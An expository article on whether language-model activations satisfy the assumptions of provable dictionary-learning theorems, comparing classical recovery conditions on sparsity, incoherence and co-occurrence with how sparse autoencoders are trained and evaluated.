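# Whether language-model activations satisfy the assumptions of provable dictionary learning

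## Dictionary learning, sparse autoencoders and the question between them

Dictionary learning is a problem in statistics and signal processing. Someone has a large collection of vectors, suspects that each is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and wants to work out the list from the vectors alone. The list is the dictionary, and its directions, each of length 1, are its atoms. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain assumptions about the atoms and how the sums arise, an algorithm with enough data will return the right atoms, up to order and sign.

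Since about 2023, researchers have applied the idea to language models. They train a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the vectors that a language model computes while it processes text. They hope that the atoms the SAE learns are the units in which the language model represents things, perhaps one direction for French text and another for legal citations. The theorems support this hope only if the vectors meet the theorems' assumptions, which people who train SAEs rarely check.

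### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of n numbers for each token, called the activation. In Pythia-160M, a small open model that researchers often use, n is 768.

The individual coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). On this account, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being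 a question or mentioning dogs.

An n-dimensional space can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Suppose the model reads a feature's strength by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction. Every other active feature then leaks into the reading in proportion to the inner product between the two directions. If k features are active, each with strength at most 1, and no two directions have an inner product above ε/k, the leaks add up to at most ε. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use this argument in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* to show that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for m features, so m can grow exponentially with n. The argument requires k to be small, because the leaks would swamp the readings if most features were active at once.

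This shows that superposition is possible, but not that it occurs in language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They cite work in which neurons respond to several unrelated things even though there are enough neurons for each thing to have its own.

Superposition builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models store features as directions. Garg and colleagues split this hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with the feature strengths as weights. Linear accessibility means that an inner product is enough to recover each strength. The second claim requires more dimensions. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions suffice for m features with k active at once. Doubling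 k then roughly doubles the dimensions required, whereas with linear decoding it roughly quadruples them.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak version, in which only some do. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations, which supports the weak version. The strong version faces counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. Dictionary learning seems to need something close to the strong version, because it must treat any part of an activation that is not a sparse sum of atoms as noise.

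### The equation y = Ax + noise

Write y for an activation. The generative model behind dictionary learning says that

y = Ax + noise,

where A is a table of n rows and m columns whose columns are the atoms, and x is a list of m coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The atoms with nonzero coefficients form the support of y, and the number of them is the sparsity k. When m is greater than n the dictionary is overcomplete. One of the first papers to train SAEs on language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), takes this equation as its starting supposition, with the atoms as unknown "ground truth network features".

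Take three atoms in two dimensions:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

The activation y = (1.2, 1.6) equals 2a₃, but it also equals 1.2a₁ + 1.6a₂, 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ + a₃, and infinitely many other mixtures, since there are three unknown coefficients and only two equations. If we know that k = 1, only 2a₃ is possible. Knowing that k = 2 would help much less. For example, the activation (3, 1) equals three two-term mixtures, 3a₁ + a₂, 2.25a₁ + 1.25a₃, and −3a₂ + 5a₃.

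In sparse coding, the task considered so far, the atoms are known and only the coefficients have to be found. In dictionary learning, both are unknown. The task is still easy in two dimensions when k = 1 and there is little noise, because a plot of a few thousand activations shows three lines through the origin, one along each atom. When k = 2, the points spread over the plane and no lines are visible. Activations in 768 dimensions can't be plotted, but the same geometry applies. Each support of k atoms spans a k-dimensional subspace, and two subspaces whose supports share exactly one atom normally intersect along that atom's line.

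### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into coefficients, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an approximate activation:

z = ReLU(W(y − b) + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

Training adjusts W, D, b and c, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one hidden unit, or latent. The matching column of D, usually held at length 1, is the learned atom. The trainer chooses the number of latents, and this choice does not depend on m.

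In the original version, training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients:

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

This sum is the L1 norm. Counting the nonzero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays flat under small changes to the weights, so it gives gradient descent a gradient of zero. The L1 norm does have a useful gradient, and penalizing it favors sparser codes. In the example above, writing (1.2, 1.6) as 2a₃ gives an L1 norm of 2, while writing it as 1.2a₁ + 1.6a₂ gives 2.8. But the penalty also makes the coefficients too small, an effect known as shrinkage that is common in L1-trained SAEs. With only the third latent active, the loss is (2 − z₃)² + λz₃, which is minimized at z₃ = 2 − λ/2. For λ = 0.4 the best coefficient is 1.8, although the true one is 2.

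Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest encoder outputs and sets the others to zero. If the encoder takes inner products with the three atoms, (1.2, 1.6) gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Keeping one latent returns 2a₃, which is exactly right. Keeping two returns 1.6a₂ + 2a₃ = (1.2, 3.2), whose second coordinate is twice what it should be. A trained encoder would adjust its weights to reduce the error, but it would still have to use a second latent that the data do not need. Later variants are less rigid. BatchTopK spreads one budget over a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

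People usually describe an SAE with two statistics, L0 and the share of dead latents. L0 is the mean number of latents active per token. The trainer sets it directly in a TopK SAE and adjusts it through λ in an L1 SAE. Dead latents are those that never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in an SAE of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 with countermeasures.

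An SAE needs less compute than older dictionary-learning methods, most of which solve a new optimization problem for every vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the older methods and preferred the SAE because it scales to billions of activations, and because it is about as powerful as a layer of the language model, whereas a stronger method might find features that the model cannot use. However, a recovery theorem about an older algorithm does not automatically apply to an SAE. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that the classical formulation is strictly linear, while the SAE replaces the sparse-coding step with a nonlinear encoder.

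### Existence, identifiability and recovery

People who say that an SAE has "found the model's features" are making three claims at once, and each answers a different question.

1. Does a true dictionary exist, meaning a finite A for which the activations really are sparse sums plus a little noise?
2. If it exists, do the activations determine it, or would some other dictionary fit them equally well? This is identifiability.
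3. If they determine it, does a given algorithm, run for a realistic time on realistic data, find it?

Low reconstruction error does not settle any of these questions. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, without learning any structure.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) postulate that a true dictionary exists and prove that it is essentially unique if the supports are varied enough. They say plainly that this identifiability result gives no evidence for the postulate, and they concede that some readers might find the conclusion so strong that it counts against the postulate. They then derive what SAEs should look like if the postulate were true and test that on two embedding models, which produce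 one vector per text instead of one per token. One prediction is that many directions in small SAEs should reappear in every larger one, and about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents did. A true dictionary would produce this kind of result, though similarities in how SAEs are trained could presumably produce some of it too.

An experiment by Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates the gap between identifiability and recovery. They built noiseless 768-dimensional data from 4,096 random atoms, trained SAEs on it from different random seeds, and matched the learned atoms between runs. For ordinary TopK SAEs, the matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.606, which is an angle of more than 45 degrees. A modified SAE reached 0.999. It allowed negative coefficients, penalized badly overlapping atoms, and used an encoder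 that refines its output in five steps. The data evidently allowed a repeatable answer, so the TopK SAEs' lower similarity was due to the algorithm.

On activations from Pythia-160M, the same modifications lowered the figure from 0.813 to 0.797. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to optimization difficulties. They may be right, but the same figures could also arise if the activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 atoms.

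### Why the conditions are hard to check

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model to compare learned features against. Nelson and colleagues conclude that recovery of the true concepts is impossible to evaluate in this setting, and they measure agreement between runs instead. This is a weaker test because runs that agree may share a mistake, although disagreement does show that at least one run is wrong.

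Checking the conditions on what a trained SAE has learned is problematic because the SAE brings its own assumptions. The L0 of a TopK SAE can't be used to estimate k, because the trainer chooses it. Peng and colleagues, for example, used 32, 64 or 128 active latents depending on the size of the SAE. An SAE with ReLU latents cannot produce negative coefficients, whatever the signs in the activations. The number of live latents is a poor estimate of m because it depends on the methods used to prevent dead ones.

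Researchers therefore have three kinds of evidence to work with:

- Statistics of trained SAEs, such as how often latents activate, which of them activate together, and the angles between learned atoms. There is plenty of this evidence, and all of it passes through the SAE's settings.
- Tests on raw activations, which leave the SAE out. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023), for instance, applies sparse coding to the activations to test whether a few directions really do suffice. The catch is that a sparse-coding fit also presupposes a dictionary.
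- Synthetic data with known atoms, where the experimenter can score the learned dictionary against the truth. In one such experiment, which Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, report, TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of 128 atoms with 20 latents kept per input and 23.4% with 50. No experiment on a language model can produce a number like that, but the number only carries over as far as the synthetic data resemble activations.

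### What a violated condition means

The conditions in recovery theorems are sufficient for recovery but generally not necessary, so a violation removes the guarantee without showing that recovery fails. For example, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves that SAEs recover extremely sparse features. If a language model's features are active too often to meet this condition, the theorem doesn't apply to them, and an SAE may or may not find them.

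The small example shows that violating an assumption can be harmless. Many theorems assume incoherence, meaning that no two atoms point in similar directions. The atoms a₂ and a₃ violate this assumption, since their inner product is 0.8. But with k = 1 and no noise, the activations still fall on three lines, so the atoms can be read off the plot.

Other violations make the original features impossible to recover. Suppose a₁ and a₂ were always active together, with equal coefficients. Every activation containing them would lie on the diagonal through (1, 1), and a single atom along that diagonal would fit the data equally well with one fewer coefficient. Neither more data nor a better algorithm could separate them. Peng and colleagues give the general case, two features that co-occur exactly, as their reason for needing some assumption about the data.

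## What the recovery theorems assume

Several groups have proved recovery theorems for dictionary learning, each under different conditions. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) is a good starting point because it covers overcomplete dictionaries, which superposition requires, and its proof shows clearly what each condition does. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, recovers every atom up to order and sign, to within any error the user chooses.

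### The conditions for incoherent dictionaries

The theorem is about data of the form y = Ax and has five conditions. Most of them contain a constant of unspecified size that stays the same as n, m and k grow.

1. Any two atoms have an inner product of at most μ/√n in absolute value, where μ is at most of order log n. (The printed definition omits the absolute value, but the proofs use it.)
2. Each atom is active with probability of order k/m. The constant may differ between atoms, so one feature may be three times as common as another.
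3. The probability that any three given atoms are active together is at most a constant times the product of their separate probabilities.
4. A nonzero coefficient has mean zero and an absolute value between 1 and a constant C. Given the support, the coefficients are independent of each other.
5. At most k atoms are active at once, where k ≤ c · min(m^(2/5), √n/(μ log n)) and c is a small constant.

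A randomly chosen dictionary is incoherent with high probability, even if it has n^100 atoms. The condition on triples holds if every support is a random set of k atoms, but it also allows a good deal of dependence. The proof uses the same kind of bound for pairs. This bound limits the co-occurrence ratio, which is the probability that two features are active together divided by the product of their separate probabilities. It is only an upper limit, so two features that never occur together, such as French text and Korean text, satisfy it.

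The exponent of m in the last condition improves if the bound on joint probabilities holds for larger groups of atoms. For groups of ℓ atoms, the exponent is (ℓ − 1)/(2ℓ − 1), which is 2/5 for triples and 3/7 for groups of four, and approaches 1/2 as ℓ grows. But the number of samples required grows like (m/k)^(ℓ−1).

The theorem also holds with Gaussian noise, given more samples, as long as the noise is independent and uncorrelated with the dictionary. Any part of the activations that is not a sparse sum of atoms would have to behave like such noise for the theorem to apply.

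### The shared-atom test

Dictionary learning has a circular difficulty. Anyone who knew the atoms could work out the supports, and anyone who knew the supports could work out the atoms. Arora and colleagues get around this by finding out which samples have an atom in common before they know any of the atoms. They take the inner product of two samples, y with support S and y′ with support S′:

⟨y, y′⟩ = Σ xₚ x′_q ⟨aₚ, a_q⟩, summed over all p in S and q in S′.

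The inner product ⟨y, y′⟩ is a sum of up to k² terms. If the supports share exactly one atom, one term contains that atom's inner product with itself, which is 1, multiplied by two coefficients of size at least 1. All the other terms contain inner products of at most μ/√n. If the supports share no atoms, every term contains one of these small inner products. The algorithm therefore connects two samples whenever |⟨y, y′⟩| is greater than 1/2.

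The lower limit on the coefficients makes the shared term large, and incoherence makes the other terms small. The zero-mean assumption matters because an argument that allows for the worst case, in which all the other terms have the same sign, only works for k up to order n^(1/4). For example, with n = 4,096, μ = 1 and coefficients of ±1, each unwanted term is at most 1/64. With k = 5 there are 25 such terms, which add up to at most 0.39. With k = 6 there are 36, which could add up to 0.56 and make two unrelated samples look related.

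If the coefficients are independent with mean zero, the unwanted terms mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum is at most kμ/√n, compared with a worst case of k²μ/√n. For k = 10, these values are 0.16 and 1.56. This cancellation raises the limit on k from about n^(1/4) to about √n.

The remaining factor of log n is needed to prevent false connections anywhere in the data. If k = 10 and m = 65,536, only about one pair of samples in 650 shares an atom. A normally distributed sum with standard deviation 0.16 exceeds 1/2 in absolute value about once in 700 pairs, so false connections could be nearly as common as true ones.

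Missed connections do less harm because the rest of the proof allows for them. Two samples that share two atoms may go unconnected when the two large terms have opposite signs.

### From connected samples to atoms

A connection shows that two samples share an atom but not which one. To find out whether three samples all share the same atom, Arora and colleagues count the other samples that are connected to all three. If the three have an atom in common, a new sample is connected to all of them with probability at least k/(2m), because it usually suffices for the new sample to contain that atom. If they don't, the new sample must meet them through at least two different atoms. The probability of this is at most

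k⁶/m³ + 3k³s/m²,

where s is the total number of atoms shared by the three possible pairs. For the count to tell the two cases apart, k⁶/m³ must be much smaller than k/m, which means that k must be much smaller than m^(2/5). With m = 65,536 and s = 2, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 54 when k = 10 but only 1.7 when k = 50.

This step depends on the limits on joint probabilities. If two atoms almost always occurred together, the samples containing one would be nearly the same as the samples containing the other, and the algorithm could not separate the two groups. The proof would still work with considerable correlation, as long as supports overlapped in two or more atoms about k times less often than in one.

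Once the algorithm has identified which samples contain an atom, it can find the atom by averaging. It splits the samples by the sign of the atom's coefficient and averages the larger group. The other atoms cancel because their coefficients have mean zero, which leaves a multiple of that atom. If the means were not zero, one could subtract the average of the samples with the opposite sign, but this requires the atom's coefficient to be negative in some samples.

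A final stage refines the estimates by alternately solving for coefficients and atoms. On noiseless data, each round reduces the error by a constant factor, but the proof requires every estimated atom to start within 1/(100k) of a true one.

### Without zero mean or independence

Arora and colleagues also sketch a proof for a wider class of data. The coefficients may have any mean and depend on each other, but their sizes still lie between 1 and C. The co-occurrence ratio of a pair may be as large as n^ε, for some small positive ε, and the corresponding ratio for triples may grow with n, but only more slowly than n^(1/4).

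Without random signs there is no cancellation to rely on, so the shared-atom test falls back on the worst case. The condition on k becomes

k ≤ c · min(m^(1/4), n^(1/4 − ε/2)/√μ).

Correlation makes the bound stricter. At n = 4,096, allowing a co-occurrence ratio of 8 requires ε = 1/4, which reduces the value of the power-of-n term in the bound from 8 to 2.8.

The result is also less accurate. Each atom has an error of order k√μ/n^(1/4 − ε/2), which more data does not reduce. At the largest permitted k, this error is of constant order, so the guarantee is informative only for smaller k. If the hidden constant is 1, the error for n = 4,096, μ = 1, k = 2 and ε close to 0 is about 0.25, or an angle of about 14 degrees.

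The lower limit on coefficient size can also be dropped if a coefficient has some fixed chance of exceeding any given small value. The algorithm must then be modified, and it recovers the dictionary only approximately.

### A start close to the truth

Practitioners usually learn dictionaries by alternating minimization, which estimates the coefficients from the current atoms, adjusts the atoms to reduce the error, and repeats. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, analyze several methods of this kind. The simplest takes the inner product of a sample with each current atom, sets the small results to zero, and moves the atoms by a multiple of

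(y − Ax) sgn(x)ᵀ,

averaged over the samples, where A and x are the current estimates and sgn(x) holds the signs of the coefficients. The first part of this is close to what an SAE encoder does, so among the classical theorems this one is probably the nearest to SAE training.

The model behind it resembles the one above, with these differences:

- Each pair of atoms is active together with probability of order k²/m². This gives the co-occurrence ratio a floor as well as a ceiling, so features that never occur together violate the condition as stated. The central error bound in the proof uses only the ceiling.
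- There is no upper limit C on coefficient size, but very large coefficients must be extremely rare. Given the support, the coefficients only have to be independent in pairs.
- The number of atoms m is at most a constant times n.
- The spectral norm of A, which is the most that A can stretch a vector, is at most of order √(m/n).

The condition on the spectral norm prevents the atoms from crowding toward one direction, which incoherence alone does not do. If n = 4,096 and every atom has an inner product of 0.1 with one fixed direction, this adds only 0.01 to the inner product of any two atoms, less than 1/√n (about 0.016). But the spectral norm is then at least 0.1√m, which is 6.4 times √(m/n).

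Under these conditions, and with k at most of order √n/(μ log n), the learned atoms converge toward the true ones until the error is of order √(k/n). A more elaborate update makes the remaining error negligible. But the theorem applies only if each starting atom is within a distance of order 1/log n of a true one. For n = 4,096 this is about 0.12, or 7 degrees, if the constant is 1. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given atom, so the theorem does not cover an SAE that starts from random weights. Arora and colleagues note that random starts often work, and list why as an open question.

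The recovery results include a procedure for finding a good starting point. It picks two samples, weights every other sample by the product of its inner products with those two, and computes the direction in which the weighted samples vary most. If the two chosen samples share exactly one atom, this direction lies close to that atom. The procedure doesn't need to know m in advance, which is useful for language models because nobody knows m for them. However, the detailed version of the theorem has a stricter condition: μ must be at most of order √n/(k log³ n). If the hidden constant, μ and k are all set to 1, n must exceed about 24 million.

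### What other theorems relax

Three other theorems trade off assumptions, sample size and computation differently. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) studies dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013) also connects samples with large inner products, but its analysis needs fewer samples. *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) uses a more computationally demanding optimization method that allows much denser supports. The table omits constants, and its column for k also omits logarithms.

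| Theorem | Atoms | Supports and coefficients | Largest k | What it relaxes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Linearly independent, m = n | Independent, with symmetric values | √n | Needs no incoherence | No overcomplete dictionaries, no noise, n² log² n samples |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Incoherent, bounded spectral norm | Uniformly random supports, zero-mean values of limited size | Smaller of n^(1/4) and m^(1/4) | Needs only about m log m samples | Smaller k, and an error that more data do not remove |
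| Arora and colleagues | Incoherent | Bounded joint probabilities, independent zero-mean values of limited size | Smaller of √n/μ and m^(2/5) | Allows some dependence between features | More samples, and a running time that grows with their square |
| Barak and colleagues | Bounded spectral norm, m of order n | Bounded joint moments, other moments zero | n^(1−δ) for any δ > 0 | Needs no incoherence, goes beyond √n | Limited accuracy, very long running time |

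Spielman and colleagues prove that about n log n samples are enough to identify the dictionary uniquely, but their guarantee that the algorithm recovers it requires about n² log² n. For n = 4,096, with constants set to 1, that is 34,000 samples versus 1.2 billion. They suspect the algorithm needs far fewer samples than the proof requires. They also show that the limit on k is nearly tight for this type of algorithm, which fails once k is of order √(n log n).

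Barak and colleagues replace the usual conditions on supports with a condition on moments. After rescaling so that the average of xᵢᵈ is 1 for some even number d, the average of xᵢ^(d/2) xⱼ^(d/2) must be at most a small number τ for every pair of atoms. If two features are equally common and their coefficients have a fixed size, the probability of one being active given the other is at most τ. With τ = 0.05, two features that are each active on one token in a thousand could therefore occur together 50 times as often as if they were independent. But Barak and colleagues also require every average of a product of coefficients to be zero unless each coefficient appears to an even power, which random signs would ensure.

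If τ is constant, k can be a fixed fraction of n, but the running time is then of order n^(log n), or about 10^30 steps for n = 4,096. Polynomial time requires τ to shrink as n grows. Even then, the exponent depends on the accuracy required, and Arora and colleagues (2015) point out that reaching the useful accuracy of about 1/k would take exponential time.

In *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning*, Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014) explain that the shared-atom test breaks down at larger k because any two supports then overlap in many atoms. This obstacle is separate from the small inner products between atoms. Two random supports share k²/m atoms on average, which stays below 1 until k reaches √m, so a very overcomplete dictionary reaches the incoherence limit first. Their method also gets past √n, reaching a k of order n divided by a power of log n, by looking for groups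 of coordinates that rise together. The coefficients can all be positive, but the active features must be at least pairwise independent, and each atom must have its own set of large coordinates that overlaps little with those of other atoms. The running time is again more than polynomial.

Independent component analysis, an older method, does not require sparsity. But as Arora and colleagues explain, when the dictionary is overcomplete it requires the supports to be independent in groups of four, which is a much stronger assumption than an upper bound on joint probabilities.

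### The bounds at the scale of language models

The limits on k describe how fast k can grow with n, so putting in a particular n gives only a rough idea of scale. The table does this for three values of n, with μ and all unspecified constants set to 1, ε set to 0, and natural logarithms.

| n | √n | √n/log n | n^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 48 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 13.2 | 11.3 |

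The √n/log n column corresponds to the theorem with zero-mean, independent coefficients, and the n^(1/4) column to the weaker version. At these sizes the two are almost the same, because dividing by log n cancels most of the advantage of √n over n^(1/4). For n = 4,096, √n is 64, more than eight times √n/log n, so the classical results allow far fewer active features than the "about √n" sometimes given as a summary.

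Setting μ to 1 is generous. In a random dictionary of 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, a typical inner product between two atoms is about 1/64, but the largest among the two billion pairs is about 0.1, so μ is about 6. The limits for n = 4,096 then fall to 1.3 and 3.3.

The constants could move these figures in either direction, though the proofs describe c as small. Agarwal and colleagues give some of their constants explicitly. One condition requires k³ to be less than about m/1,536, which allows at most three active atoms when m = 65,536. Their conditions for exact recovery with coefficients of ±1 are stricter. Even in the easy case of k = 1, they hold only if n is above a billion. Constants like these reflect how the proof works much more than where recovery actually fails.

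The growth rate in k seems more meaningful in practice, because Arora and colleagues (2015) report that alternating minimization also does not appear to work in experiments when k is much larger than √n/(μ log n).

The number of samples can be worked out in the same way. The theorem with zero-mean coefficients requires on the order of

(m²/k²) log m + mk² log m + m log m log(1/error)

samples. For m = 65,536 and k = 50, the first term is about 19 million and the second about 1.8 billion. The third is about 3 million for an error of 0.01. The large middle term comes from the refinement stage, which needs a starting error below 1/(100k), while averaging needs a number of samples proportional to 1/error². Keeping the factor of 100 would multiply the 1.8 billion by 10,000. And k = 50 is well above the limits in the table, so the theorem might not apply even with that many samples.

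Collecting 1.8 billion activations is feasible, since people already train SAEs on billions. Running time is the bigger obstacle, because it grows with the square of the number of samples. Comparing every pair takes about 1.7 × 10^18 inner products, and with k = 50 about 4% of the pairs would share an atom, giving a graph with some 6 × 10^16 connections. Doubling k would quadruple the number of samples and multiply the running time by 16. The alternating methods of 2015 avoid comparing every pair and need only about mk samples per step, which is 3.3 million here before logarithmic factors. However, they require a good initial estimate of the dictionary.

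## How many features are active at once

If all unspecified constants equal 1, the classical recovery theorems allow about eight active features at n = 4,096. SAEs for models of that size usually activate 50 or 100 latents per token. That would be far over the limit if each active latent were one active feature, but the number of latents the SAE activates (L0) can differ greatly from the number of features active in the model's activations (k).

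### Why L0 is not an estimate of k

The trainer chooses L0, and the choices differ widely. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of TopK SAEs, includes versions with 50 and 100 active latents for every layer of Qwen3-8B. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 32 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has the same dimension, and *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 192 for two smaller Qwen3 models. The sixfold difference between these last two papers is not evidence that the smaller models have more active features.

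Even with the same settings, L0 depends on the training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B with one setting and the smallest data budget, L0 was 85.6 with randomly selected training data and 63.4 with training data chosen by a selection method. L0 can differ because trainers usually convert a BatchTopK SAE to a fixed threshold after training, and the number of latents above the threshold then varies with the tokens.

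The number of latents also affects how many must be active. Peng and colleagues postulate that a true dictionary exists. If it does, and its supports are varied enough, any well-behaved smaller dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must use at least 2k atoms for some activations. An SAE with too few latents must therefore activate more of them or have a larger error. In Peng and colleagues' experiments on embedding models, some broad latents split into narrower ones as SAEs grew, then reappeared in the largest SAEs. This did not happen when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that too low an L0 had caused it.

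SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained, and with a higher L0 they could explain more. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on ten language models. In most of these models, over 90% of the variance lies along a single direction, so explained variance mainly measures how well the SAE reconstructs that direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. Across the models, this share ranged from 12% to 33%. Some of it may be noise, and some may come from features the SAE left out because only 64 latents can be active at once.

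L0 can also overcount active features, because the same SAEs often reconstruct the dominant direction from several latents that point partly along it when one would be enough.

L0 is an average over tokens, while the theorems limit the number of active features in every activation. That number probably varies. *SoftSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that learns how many latents to use for each input and uses more for complex ones. *AdaptiveK* (2025) also uses more for complex inputs, but by design, since it sets the number from a measure of text complexity, within a range the trainer picks. A plain TopK SAE hides this variation because it uses the same number of latents for every input. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that when the number is fixed, a latent can drop out because others outrank it, even when the evidence for it remains.

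### Measuring sparsity without an SAE

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) is an early attempt to estimate k directly. It uses alternating minimization and finds the coefficients with a greedy search. The search picks the atom that has the largest inner product with the activation, sets the coefficient to this inner product minus λ/2, and subtracts the atom scaled by this coefficient from the activation. It then repeats these steps on the remainder until the next coefficient would not be positive.

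The obvious estimate of k is the number of nonzero coefficients, but on synthetic data this count was too high. The raw value of the loss is no better, because it changes with the scale of the activations. The paper therefore proposes two other measures:

average coefficient norm = ‖x‖₁ / (largest coefficient)

normalized loss = (‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁) / (λ · largest coefficient)

Both use averages over the data, and they agree when the reconstruction is perfect. They count each feature in proportion to its strength, so coefficients of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 give 2.6, whereas k is 4.

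To test the measures, the paper generated 16,384 activations in 256 dimensions from 1,024 random atoms, with a little noise, and fitted a dictionary of 2,048 atoms to them. Each active coefficient was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the correct result was half the number of active atoms. Both measures were accurate up to a result of about 20, which corresponds to roughly 40 active atoms, and then leveled off. Fitting a dictionary of 4,096 atoms made little difference. With 2,048 true atoms instead of 1,024, the measures were accurate up to about 32.

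The paper also applied the measures to three kinds of data that are not sparse sums of atoms:

- Gaussian vectors with no preferred direction.
- The same kind of vectors with extremely variable lengths.
- Vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1, apart from scaling.

Both measures were clearly higher for these controls than for the sparse data. The separation was worse in 64 dimensions, where 20 active atoms are a large fraction of n.

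On token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, the normalized loss was far below the Gaussian value for every BERT, TinyStories and GPT model the paper tested. It was also in the range where the measure had been accurate on synthetic data, and it increased more slowly than n. In four small BERT models running on Wikipedia text, all layers looked sparse. The embedding layer was the sparsest, and the last layers were sparser than the middle ones.

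These results provide little evidence about whether k is below the limit in a current model. The embeddings contain no context, and the BERT models are tiny. The measures would probably not work on a model with as many as 100 active features. The penalty λ was also adjusted for each BERT model until the fit explained at least 98% of the variance. It varied by a factor of almost four, so comparisons between the models partly reflect differences in λ.

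The controls are also a rather weak test, because all three kinds have equal variance in every direction. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and data concentrated in a few directions would look sparser even without any true atoms. A Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations would have been a stronger test.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied what goes wrong when an SAE's L0 differs from the true number of active features, then looked for the same symptoms in language models.

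Their main toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The probability that a feature is active falls from 0.345 for the first to 0.05 for the last, and the correlations between features are random. They give the average number of active features, the "true L0", as 11, but the printed probabilities add up to only 9.9. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 15 million samples with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18.

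With 11 latents active at once, the SAE recovered the features. With 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features. With 5, every latent was a mixture, and those for common features were especially bad. Each latent also contained components of the features correlated with its own, and these were negative when the correlation was negative. For example, if French poetry and Harry Potter were negatively correlated, the latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

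The SAE learns these mixtures because they reduce its error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with two perpendicular atoms, coefficients of 1, and an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. The first atom is active alone in 40% of activations, both are active in another 40%, and neither is active in the rest. A latent along the first atom gives an error of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, for an average of 0.4 over all activations. Turning the latent partway toward the second atom, to (0.83, 0.55), changes these errors to 0.31 and 0.08 and lowers the average to 0.15.

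The same thing happened in the toy model. With L0 = 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct atoms and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. People often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct dictionary would look worse than the trained one on such a plot.

A theorem in the paper generalizes this, assuming perpendicular atoms and an SAE that has no biases and uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder. If some activations contain more features than the SAE can activate, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent would move away from it even if it started there.

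The theorem predicts positive mixing whenever features occur together, even by chance. But in a smaller toy model with five features, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The trained SAEs' biases may explain the difference, because they can absorb the average contribution of a missing feature.

In the smaller model, two features were active on average. Setting the SAE's L0 slightly too low, at 1.8, was enough to move it away from the correct atoms, even though training started from them. With L0 below 1.7, its latents hardly resembled the true features. However, each feature in this model was active 40% of the time, much more often than researchers expect of most features in a language model.

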